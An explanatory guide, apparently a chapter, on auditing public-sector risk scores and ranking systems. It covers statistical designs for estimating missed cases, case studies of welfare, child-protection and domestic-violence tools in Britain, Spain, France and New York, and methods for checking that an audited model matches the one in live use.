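Suppose a child protection agency flags 100 families, and children in 40 of them would come to harm without help. If the agency prevents harm in 20 of those 40 families, its records will show harm in only the other 20. An auditor relying on those records would put the precision at 20%, although 40% of the warnings were right.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on pneumonia patients' records that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withdrawn the care that made these patients appear low-risk.

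The records can make a score look better or worse than it is, depending on which outcome the auditor tests it against. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 4,752 child protection referrals in Northampton County in the United States. When supervisors could see a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. An auditor who tested the score against later reports would therefore probably underrate it. An auditor who tested it against foster placements would overrate it, because the score had led to some of those placements.

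The referrals where supervisors did not see the score are a better test of its accuracy, though still an imperfect one, because staff will have helped some of those children too.

### Random checks below the cutoff

The most direct way to find misses is to investigate a random sample of the cases that the ranking left out. If the office checks 90 of its 900 unopened reports, it will find 1.5 urgent ones on average. The probability that it finds none is

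P(none) = C(885, 90) / C(900, 90) ≈ 0.20

Here 885 is the number of unopened reports that are not urgent. The office would therefore find no urgent reports about one time in five, and might conclude that it isn't missing any.

If the office checked 300 reports, the chance of finding no urgent ones would be less than 1 in 400, but it can normally investigate only 100 a month. It could use less of its capacity by reserving 10 of those 100 places for randomly chosen reports, which would give 90 checks in nine months.

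The office could also check a larger share of the reports just below the cutoff. Of the 15 missed reports, 11 ranked between 101st and 300th and four ranked lower. Checking 60 reports from the upper band and 30 from the lower one would find about 3.5 urgent reports on average instead of 1.5. But each urgent report found in the upper band would represent about three others, while one from the lower band would represent 23. A single urgent report found in the lower band could therefore change the estimate substantially, so this design is only slightly more precise.

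Random checks rely on the investigator finding the truth. Staff who know that a case came from the bottom of the list may look less carefully, so the auditor should ask whether they knew.

### Comparing cases on either side of the cutoff

The reports ranked 100th and 101st are usually much alike, but an office with a cutoff at 100 investigates only the 100th. An auditor who can see a later outcome for both, such as a hospital admission within a month, can estimate the effect of the investigation by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

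Suppose 6% of 600 people just above the cutoff are hospitalized within a year, compared with 10% of 600 people just below it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 7. An auditor who ignored the effect of the investigations would conclude that the ranking had put these people in the wrong order.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cutoff and nobody moves cases across it on purpose. If nurses raise the scores of patients who worry them, the patients just above the cutoff will differ from those just below. An unusual cluster of cases just above the cutoff is a warning sign that people are moving cases across it.

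The cutoff may also only partly determine which cases are investigated, as in France, where benefit inspectors consider travel as well as scores. The auditor must then divide the difference in outcomes across the cutoff by the difference in the share of cases investigated. If inspectors visited 80% of households just above the line and 30% just below it, a 4-point difference in outcomes would imply an effect of 8 points per visit. The result applies only near the cutoff, not to the report ranked 900th.

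### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Some people investigate, admit or release far more cases than their colleagues. If cases are assigned at random, an auditor can use these people's cases to learn about the kinds of cases their colleagues would leave out.

In a 2018 study of bail in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. They then had an algorithm pick some of these defendants to jail, until the release rate fell to that of stricter judges. The defendants who remained free committed fewer crimes than those the stricter judges had released.

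The same idea could work for the office. Suppose two supervisors each receive 200 reports at random from just below the usual cutoff. One opens 20 and finds three urgent, while the other opens 100 and finds nine. The second supervisor found six more urgent reports by opening 80 more, so about 7.5% of the reports that only the second supervisor would open are urgent. How many of the reports that neither would open are urgent remains unknown.

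This calculation assumes that the second supervisor would have opened everything the first one did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, shows how this assumption can fail. Senior screeners referred far more cases for investigation than less experienced ones did, even when the scores were equal. The less experienced screeners also followed the scores more closely, so the two groups seem to have chosen different kinds of case. An auditor therefore could not treat the seniors' choices as the juniors' choices plus some extra ones.

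### Reporting a range

An auditor who cannot use any of these remedies can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. For the office, recall is

recall = 35 / (35 + m)

where m is the unknown number of urgent reports among the 900. The range for m depends on what the auditor knows or is willing to assume. The third row below supposes that two of the last 20 reports the office investigated were urgent.

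| Evidence or assumption about the 900 | m | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–900 | 4–100% |
| Urgent no more often than the 100 investigated (35%) | 0–315 | 10–100% |
| Urgent no more often than the last 20 investigated (10%) | 0–90 | 28–100% |
| A random check of 90 found one urgent report | 1–52 | 40–97% |

The first range is certain to be right but almost useless. The next two assume that urgency does not increase further down the list, which is partly what the auditor is trying to find out. The third also relies heavily on just 20 reports. The last range needs no such assumption, but it is a 95% confidence interval, so it will sometimes be wrong.

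If the random check had found no urgent cases, m could still be as high as 34 and recall as low as 51%. An auditor should publish that range and the assumption behind it, because "no urgent cases found" sounds much more reassuring than the range does.

### Separating the score from the person using it

Even complete outcome data would show only the combined results of the score and the staff. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two interact, using recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate.

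The county had introduced a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 on their risk of being removed from home within two years. The county randomly gave some teams access to the score, which they were supposed to check after discussing the report and forming a view. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

Caseworkers considered very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." They readily accepted scores that matched their own view and usually explained away those that didn't, for example by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. This argument had some merit, since the tool did not use the new report at all. In one case, they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19.

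The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and both changes led to more scrutiny of the family.

The researchers also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but this is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The 95% interval is wide enough that a score ten points higher could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by almost 80%. The study covers only one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

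The Northampton trial found a larger effect, but the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In both, the changes were concentrated among children with high scores, and a trial of 4,752 referrals can detect effects too small to show up in 207. The Northampton trial also gave the score to supervisors, whose job differed from that of the staff in the other study. Eiermann and colleagues add that a larger trial in Douglas County found caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they could see the score.

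An audit that tests only the score can therefore overstate or understate the score's effect on people. Suppose a paired test shows that changing a family's ethnicity raises its score from 8 to 12. In Douglas County, that increase would probably have changed few decisions, while a rise from 15 to 19 might have changed more. Auditors should report effects separately for each part of the scale. Decisions can also be unfair when the score is unbiased, because staff may override it more readily for one group than for another.

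Overrides can also correct the score's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child protection tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one.

To judge how much a score influences staff, an auditor needs to know what they thought before they saw it, or what similar staff decided without it. A count of overrides is not enough. Spanish police leave 95% of the scores from VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, unchanged, but they might have reached the same conclusions without the system.

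Randomly giving some staff access to a score makes it possible to compare staff with and without access, although not everyone with access will use it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a sample of 4,681, child protection workers could choose whether to consult a score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering the score, which may be smaller than the effect of reading it.

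A technical limitation can create a similar comparison by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large American county whose software could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of decisions would have changed in the same way without the tool. That assumption would fail if, for example, the county had started sending its most serious cases to morning sessions.

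### Britain's test on benefit claims

In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews can reveal overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect.

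If 30% of the claims picked by the new model turned out to be incorrect, the model would do better than the existing reviews, but that figure would not show how many incorrect claims it had missed. To find that out, DWP would need to review some claims chosen at random. In its October answer in the UK Parliament record, DWP lists the reviews among its controls against fraud and error but does not mention the test or any random comparison group. An auditor should first ask DWP whether it uses randomly chosen claims as a comparison.

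DWP already makes such a comparison for an older model, which flags suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP explains in its entry in the government's algorithm register, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that it mixes flagged requests with others from a stratified random sample. The staff who review them do not see a risk rating or know that the model made the referral. This is a good design because the score cannot influence the judgment that DWP uses to test it.

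DWP says that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud as the random sample. If this means that fraud is three times as common among flagged requests as among all requests, recall follows from a simple formula:

recall = share of cases flagged × (precision / share of all cases that are fraudulent)

The office with 1,000 reports flags 10% of them and does seven times as well as chance, so its recall is 70%. DWP's model would catch about 15% of the fraud if it flagged 5% of requests, and about 60% if it flagged 20%. The scale of the model's use is withheld from the register entry, so outsiders cannot tell how much fraud it misses.

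The random sample could also help show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others. But DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, compares confirmed fraud between groups only among flagged requests. It also counts a referral as correct if staff refused the payment, so any mistaken refusals make the model look better.

Estimates of the total fraud in advances are too imprecise to fill the gap. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a DWP letter to MPs, gives ranges of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that fraud could have increased. According to the summary, DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud precisely.

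DWP does run random checks on Universal Credit as a whole. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* describes an annual sample of around 12,900 claims across several benefits, chosen without regard to any risk score. Officials ask the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements. DWP could run its new model on the Universal Credit claims in this sample, using the data it held before each check, and count how many of the incorrect claims fall below the cutoff. That would give a direct estimate of recall without any extra reviews.

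The published results of the sample cannot replace this calculation. They show that DWP overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25, but that is a share of money, while the 20% of reviewed claims that were incorrect is a share of claims. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show how much better than chance the reviews are.

An auditor should also ask for separate figures on overpayments and underpayments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that claimants across all DWP benefits missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own errors. If the new model predicts only overpayments, it may rank these people's claims near the bottom, where no one would review them and discover that the claimants are owed more.

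## Auditing without scores or queries

DWP has at least published a fairness assessment and a register entry, but some audited bodies release no scores or case records and let nobody test the system. An auditor can still look for the ranking's effects in records that others keep, build a stand-in model, or use internal documents to work out how the system operates.

### Tracing consequences in Spain

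VioGén, the Spanish police's risk assessment system, covers women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 indicators, such as whether the man has used a weapon, as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The level determines how closely the police protect the woman, from an occasional check to a guard at her home. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels.

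Eticas, a Barcelona firm that audits algorithms, approached Spain's interior ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after enlisting a member of parliament. It offered a free, confidential audit, but the ministry neither accepted nor released its data. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) instead used a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners.

Eticas took the 585 homicides from 2009 to 2019 and removed those in Catalonia and the Basque Country, where VioGén is not in use. Of the remaining 475 women, 126 had previously reported violence to the police. Eticas counted a case as missed if the woman had made a report but received no protection, which was true of 71 of the 126 (56%). The other 55 were killed despite receiving protection.

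These counts are not all consistent. Eticas gives 347 in one place as the number of women killed and in another as the number of those women who had made no report. The second reading fits its claim that 73% had made no report, since 347 is 73% of 473 (347 + 126), but that total is two short of 475. The gap hardly affects the results, but an auditor should account for every exclusion because the audited body will probably look for such errors.

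The definition of a missed case is a bigger problem. Eticas sometimes describes these women as lacking police protection and sometimes as lacking a protection order, which in Spain comes from a judge. The public record does not contain VioGén's scores. Eticas would count a case as VioGén's miss if VioGén rated the woman at high risk but the judge refused an order, and as a success if VioGén rated her at low risk but the judge granted one.

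Outsiders have occasionally seen the real scores. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a leaked document on 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor. VioGén had put 14 of them at the two lowest risk levels. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a judicial review of 98 homicides had found 55 women at those levels. That is 56%, the same as Eticas's overall figure, which may therefore be about right, but the match does not show that Eticas's proxy classified each woman correctly.

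### What a record of deaths leaves out

Eticas then compared groups of women:

| | Protected | Not protected | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women with a prior report | 55 | 71 | 44% |
| With children | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Without children | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| Spanish | 34 | 46 | 43% |
| Foreign | 21 | 25 | 46% |
| Aged 54 or under | 50 | 61 | 45% |
| Aged 55 or over | 5 | 9 | 36% |

Eticas's main finding is a 44% difference in recall between women with and without children. It got this figure by dividing the actual gap, 19 percentage points, by the overall rate. With only 21 women in the smaller group, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 41 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Eticas concludes that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower scores, although it could not have observed this.

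The table could also look this way if VioGén had treated women with and without children equally, because a record of deaths omits any women whom protection saved. A woman without children may find it easier to break off all contact with a violent man, while a mother may have to hand the children over to him for visits. If protection therefore saved more of the women without children, those in that group who died would mostly be women who had never received it.

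The same problem affects the overall rate. If protection had saved another 55 women, the true share of endangered women who received it would be 110 out of 181, or 61%. Nobody knows how many women protection saved, but 44% is probably too low as an estimate of recall, even if protection is a good proxy for the score.

A record of deaths also cannot show false alarms. A tool that rated every woman at extreme risk would have perfect recall in this sample. VioGén's developers reported that a homicide scale they added in 2019 flagged 84% of the homicides in their own study and 40% of the other cases. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women is killed after reporting. If both figures hold in practice, the scale would flag about 4,000 other women for each one killed, and none of those 4,000 would appear in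 Eticas's data.

Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the start, argues that it should be judged on how well it predicts new assaults, because homicides are too rare. That seems fair for a tool that mainly predicts repeat violence. By that standard, a 2017 study by López Ossorio's team found an AUC between 0.66 and 0.80. But only the ministry holds the case-by-case data, and most published studies come from people who helped to develop VioGén or have ties to the ministry or the police. López Ossorio also declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

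Eticas learned from research López Ossorio had already published that, in an earlier version, the developers had set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. A fixed threshold doesn't move when more women report, so Eticas goes too far when it infers that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as police resources allow. The number of women rated at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But the finding does show that "low risk" partly reflects a cutoff based on capacity, which a woman given that rating is unlikely to realise.

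### What interviews add

Eticas also interviewed 31 women whose cases had gone through VioGén and two representatives of the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation that helped with the audit. Seven lawyers answered a questionnaire. About a third of the women did not know their risk level, and one thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. Another said that police in one city had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in a second city accepted it, and VioGén rated her at high risk. Even complete access to the scores would not have revealed that police in the first city had turned her away.

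The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The women came from the foundation's network, so their experiences may not be typical, as Eticas acknowledges. More than 80% reported problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. A woman can find a question confusing and still answer it correctly, so these problems don't necessarily mean that the data was poor or biased in 80% of cases, although Eticas treats them as evidence of that.

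In Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing*, the Eticas researcher Iliyana Nalbantova says that such audits can never be comprehensive but can raise "flags". That reasonably describes the VioGén audit, which gave good grounds for demanding the scores but not for saying which women the system underrates.

VioGén has also changed. The 2019 version added the homicide scale and warnings about children at risk. López Ossorio said that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Eticas studied homicides only up to 2019, so they provide little evidence about that version. In January 2025 the ministry launched VioGén 2, which removed the "unappreciated" level, so every woman who makes a report is now rated at low risk or above.

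### Running the French score on invented households

A stand-in model is easiest to build when the audited body has released a formula, even an old one. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* describes how French campaigners ran the code they had obtained for two earlier versions of the family-benefit score on typical households that they had made up. A member's question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains the calculation. Each fact about a household has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds these up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The usual conversion is

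score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A household with a total of 0 would score 0.50. A single fact with a coefficient of 0.89 would raise the score to 0.71, above the cutoff of roughly 0.6 that Lighthouse Reports estimated.

La Quadrature du Net found that low income, unemployment, living in a deprived area and spending a large share of income on rent all raised the score. Receiving a disability benefit while working had one of the strongest effects. Because the campaigners had the formula, there is little doubt about how it treated such households. But invented households cannot show how many real households resemble them, or which real households inspectors visited.

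The larger problem was that the formula was out of date. La Quadrature du Net dates the second version to 2014–2018, while Caf says it began using the successor at the end of 2019. Either way, Caf was already using a different model when the campaigners published their analysis in November 2023.

Caf replaced that model too in January 2026 and published the new one's weights. The new model does not use sex, nationality, address, previous checks or how often people contact the agency. It also does not use disability benefits, because the statistical selection of variables excluded them. The finding about disabled workers therefore no longer applies directly, although other inputs, such as income, could still affect them.

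Outsiders can now test the current formula themselves. Caf gives the weights as odds ratios, which multiply a household's odds of having a large, lasting overpayment. Here are two invented households under the formula for the period since Caf began filling in income declarations automatically:

| Fact | Household 1 | Factor | Household 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Couple, both working | 0.8 | Single parent, working | 1 |
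| Income, relative to the minimum wage | At least twice | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 times | 1 |
| Average monthly benefits | Under €200 | 1 | €200 to €1,400 | 1.8 |
| In-work benefit included in that | None | 1 | Over €250 a month | 2.6 |
| Product | | 0.32 | | 4.68 |

Based on these facts alone, the second household's odds of such an overpayment are about 15 times the first's. If the first household had a 2% risk, the second's would be about 23%.

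To find out why, an auditor can change one fact at a time. If the single parent had no income and no in-work benefit but still received between €200 and €1,400 in other benefits, the product would fall from 4.68 to 1.8. This supports Caf's statement that the model targets households with low incomes more than those with none. It doesn't settle whether targeting the working poor is fair. Caf defends it by saying that their incomes change often and the rules for their benefits are complicated, so they make more mistakes.

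An auditor who uses only this formula will get some scores wrong until March 2027. Until then, Caf combines it with a second formula for the months before automatic declarations, so the same household can score differently depending on the month.

### Imitating emergency nurses

If auditors have records of decisions but no formula, they can train a model to imitate the decisions. Zaccour and colleagues mention such copies, often called shadow models, as a workaround for limited access. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, imitated people instead of software. They wanted to know whether nurses treat men and women with the same symptoms differently, which is hard to test in a working emergency department. They used more than 140,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital and proceeded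 in three steps:

1. Train a language model on part of the records to predict which of the five triage levels the nurse had chosen.
2. Have a second language model rewrite each remaining record with the patient's sex changed and everything else the same.
3. Give both versions to the first model and compare the levels it predicts.

Two people, one of them an emergency doctor, checked 500 of the rewritten records. They agreed on all but six and found none where the rewriting had changed any medical facts apart from the references to sex.

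Switching the sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of the 72,444 pairs. The female version got the less urgent level in about 4.8% of pairs and the male version in about 3.7%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 1.3). The researchers repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and found a difference of 2.2 points.

These effects are small. In Bordeaux, the predicted level for the female version was on average 0.011 less urgent on the five-level scale. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a 1.1-percentage-point difference across France would mean about 110,000 less urgent ratings for women each year, but they warn against taking this as a count of harmed patients. The estimate holds only if nurses behave exactly as the model does.

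Some results suggest that the model reacts to more than sex. When the researchers changed only the wording of the notes, the predictions became more urgent, whether the change was from male to female or the reverse. When they changed only the sex field, the predictions became less urgent in both directions. The researchers think the two kinds of marker have opposite effects. A simpler explanation is that the model reacts to the mismatch, and a note about "him" in a record marked "female" disrupts its predictions. The main result avoids this problem because the researchers changed both parts of the record together.

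The method can also miss bias that occurred before the nurse chose a level. If a nurse takes a woman's pain less seriously and records it as mild, the rewritten record will describe a man with mild pain, and both versions will get the same level.

### Measuring how good the copy is

Fidelity is how closely a stand-in matches the original. An auditor should measure it on cases that the stand-in did not see in training. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

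κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O_ij / Σ(i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the share of cases that the nurse put at level i and the model at level j, and E_ij is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. A difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

The model scored 0.718 in Bordeaux and 0.603 in Boston. Published studies of agreement between human experts report values from 0.61 to 0.81, so the model agrees with the recorded decisions about as well as experts agree with each other. Measuring only how often the model came within one level of the nurse would have been almost useless, because the Bordeaux model did so in 98.9% of cases and the weakest method the researchers tried, with a kappa of only 0.50, did so in 97.8%.

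Even a good kappa does not show that the stand-in has the original's biases. For the Boston data, the researchers trained another model after removing every reference to sex. The average difference between predictions for men and women fell from 0.033 to 0.0005 of a level, and kappa rose slightly, to 0.627. The two models imitated the nurses about equally well even though only one responded to the patient's sex, so an auditor cannot use kappa alone to determine which is closer to the nurses in how it treats men and women.

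The researchers offer one piece of evidence that the effect comes from the nurses' decisions. In Bordeaux, the model's inputs included the nurse's sex, and the difference between male and female patients appeared mainly for female nurses. They argue that random errors in the model would not follow that pattern. This supports their explanation, but about 78% of these records came from female nurses, so the model had much less data on how male nurses behave.

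The same problem arises with ranked lists. Suppose a stand-in for the system at the office with 1,000 reports picks 90 of the real system's top 100. The real top 100 includes 20 reports involving group B. The ten reports the stand-in misses could all involve group B, or the ten it picks instead could, so its list could include anywhere from 10 to 30 group B reports. An auditor who used that list to estimate how often the office investigates group B could be off by half.

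An auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group and near the capacity cutoff. The auditor can add a known bias to some of the recorded decisions, train a new stand-in on them, and check whether the test finds a bias of the right size. The auditor can also build several stand-ins with different methods. If they disagree about the bias, the result reflects the method more than the audited body.

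All of these checks require at least some of the original system's decisions. If the auditor has none, people who have requested their own data may be able to supply a few real scores for comparison. Otherwise, the auditor can only say how a system of this kind might behave.

### Working from documents in New York

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) investigates suspected child abuse. Since 2018 it has used a model to predict which children are likely to suffer severe harm. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the model using mainly an internal technical audit, which the journalists obtained through a public records request.

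The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. Its inputs include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings and the length of calls to the agency about the child. Senior specialists review the families with the highest scores and can tell investigators to do more interviews or consult experts. ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year, but the specialists can review only 200 or 300 cases a month.

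ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. A lawyer who represents parents told The Markup that nothing in the files she receives for court suggests that such tools were used. An audit based on complaints or court files would therefore have found nothing.

An auditor should give more weight to an internal document's admissions of fault than to its praise. ACS acknowledges in its audit that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and that some variables, such as geography, may partly stand in for race. It also warns that the model's predictions of severe harm are more likely to be wrong than right. ACS had little reason to invent these faults. Its finding that the model beat the agency's old selection criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old, is plausible but needs independent confirmation.

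Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) adds that the internal audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". ACS attributes this partly to bias and partly to real differences between the groups. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributes, because the cases come from a system that investigates Black families far more often than white ones.

Gaps in an audited body's own checks can matter as much as the checks it has done. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency had not studied whether the extra reviews affect the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed from home, and that such an experiment was not feasible. The randomised trials of risk scores in Northampton and Douglas counties make the claim that it was not feasible less convincing. ACS might reasonably object to withholding a review from a child at very high risk,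 but it could still compare cases just above and below the cutoff.

Contracts and planning papers can supply some of the missing information. MuckRock's *Administration of Children's Services*, a page of files released after a records request, lists ethical guidelines, agreements with universities and a September 2018 draft on selecting cases for review. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* draws on 1,300 pages of public records and 36 interviews with 13 Black parents. It traces ACS's use of prediction to 2017, when the agency began using another model to monitor families receiving preventive services.

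Each kind of document answers different questions:

| Source | What outsiders learned | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly disclosures required by city law | ACS now has six algorithms | What data they learned from and how staff use them |
| Internal technical audit | The inputs, the review capacity and some known faults | Whether ACS has since changed the model |
| Agreements and drafts | Who worked with ACS and what it planned | Whether ACS carried out the plans |
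| Answers to journalists | ACS has not studied the effect of the reviews | Whether the reviews help or harm families |

An auditor can use one document to identify others to request. If an internal audit mentions differences between ethnic groups, for example, it must be based on figures for each group, and the auditor can request those.

Internal documents can also become evidence in court. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), by the French trade union federation Solidaires, reports that the groups challenging the benefit score obtained an internal study from 2025 and submitted it to the court that December. The groups say the study acknowledges the algorithm's discriminatory effects, while Caf maintains that the variables in its new model are justified. They could both be right if the study concerns the older model, so anyone relying on it needs to check which version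 it examined.

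## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Auditors who run their own tests also need to know which version they examined, because even a careful audit can describe a system that nobody uses. This can happen in three ways.

The version in use may have changed since the test. Caf replaced its model in January 2026, and OpenAI says it updates ChatGPT Health continuously. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a language model provider can make without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, using less precise arithmetic, rewriting the hidden instructions or cutting reasoning time.

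A test copy may use the same model as the live system but produce a different ranking because it lacks the live system's settings or data. For example, a hospital might use lower thresholds than the supplier's defaults, or its live system might receive laboratory results that the copy does not.

The audited body may also answer auditors differently from everyone else. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. Honest mistakes are probably more common, so an auditor should start with the easy checks that catch them.

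### Recording versions and repeating cases

For every answer, the auditor should record the date, the model's version and the settings used, including the capacity cutoff. The audited body can also compute a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. A matching hash a year later shows that the file is the same, but not that the live system uses it.

The next check is to submit a fixed set of cases at regular intervals. Suppose an auditor submits 200 vignettes twice on the same day, and four get a different triage level the second time. Three months later, 18 get a different level than they did on the first day. That is well above the system's ordinary variation, so the auditor should ask what changed. If the system uses a fixed formula, even one changed score is enough reason to ask.

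An auditor who tests for a change every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. A 0.4% threshold lowers that risk to about 5%. Unchanged answers also don't prove that the system is the same. If an update affects one case in 100, a random set of 200 cases will include none of the affected ones 13% of the time.

The set also needs cases with different correct answers. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Their first test used only primes, and measured accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. When they added numbers that were not prime, the drop was from 84% to 51%. The model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". A set of vignettes containing only emergencies would likewise exaggerate the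 change if a triage system became slightly less cautious.

### Comparing test answers with real results

An auditor can repeat cases on a test copy to see whether the copy has changed, but the live system may have differed from it from the start. To check this, the auditor needs results that real people received, such as the scores and data that claimants in the EU can request. They can then enter the same data into the test copy and compare the scores.

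If the scores match for 50 people chosen at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two systems differ in no more than about 6% of cases. People who volunteer their records are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide.

The pattern of mismatches can suggest their cause. If the copy gives different scores only to patients who had blood tests, it probably lacks the laboratory data. If the mismatches begin on a particular date, the version probably changed then. The best records for this check are those people received before the audited body knew about the audit, because it had no reason yet to treat them specially.

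### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so comparing single answers isn't enough. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy and from the live service, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. One way is to calculate

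D = (match rate within the copy's answers) + (match rate within the live answers) − 2 × (match rate between the two)

A match rate is the probability that two randomly drawn answers are the same. If the systems are identical, D should be close to zero.

Suppose an auditor submits one borderline vignette 100 times to a test copy of a health chatbot and 100 times to the public version:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Match rate within the set |
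|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 70 | 30 | 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.580 |
| Public version | 52 | 48 | 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.501 |

The match rate between the two sets is 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.508, so D is 0.580 + 0.501 − 2 × 0.508 = 0.065. When the auditor shuffles the labels on all 200 answers, as Yan and Wu did with their TikTok accounts, only about 14 in 1,000 shuffles give a D this large, so the two versions probably differ.

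The test assumes that both versions use the same settings for choosing words, so a change in those settings would also raise D, even if the model itself were the same. A result close to zero is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. With 25 answers from each version, the auditor would usually miss a difference of this size.

For longer answers, *Model Equality Testing* counts how many characters or words agree, position by position. The 2024 paper applied this test to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

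*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, by Zhu and colleagues, that needs only one live answer per prompt. The auditor generates about 100 answers on a local copy and ranks the live answer among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks over many prompts reveals a difference. The copy must report probabilities, and a supplier might give such a copy to a hospital but would seldom give one to an outsider.

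Invented cases must stay out of a hospital's live queue, so the auditor can instead rerun past cases on the test copy and compare the results with those in the hospital's log.

### Why answers alone cannot prove honesty

All these checks are weaker if the audited body is willing to deceive the auditor. Suppose an auditor submits 500 cases and the answers look fair. A system could give those same answers and still treat other cases unfairly. If the body can also tell which cases come from the auditor, it could answer them without using the live system, and the results would show only that it was able to produce fair answers to those 500 cases.

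Choosing the cases more carefully does not solve this. In 2024 Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that if the audited body can use models flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling when estimating gaps between groups. Methods such as BAFA save queries by assuming that the answers already collected limit how the model can behave on other cases, which is not true of a sufficiently flexible model. An auditor also can't count on spotting falsified answers, since even the trained auditing programs in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues did no better than guessing when they saw only yes/no outputs.

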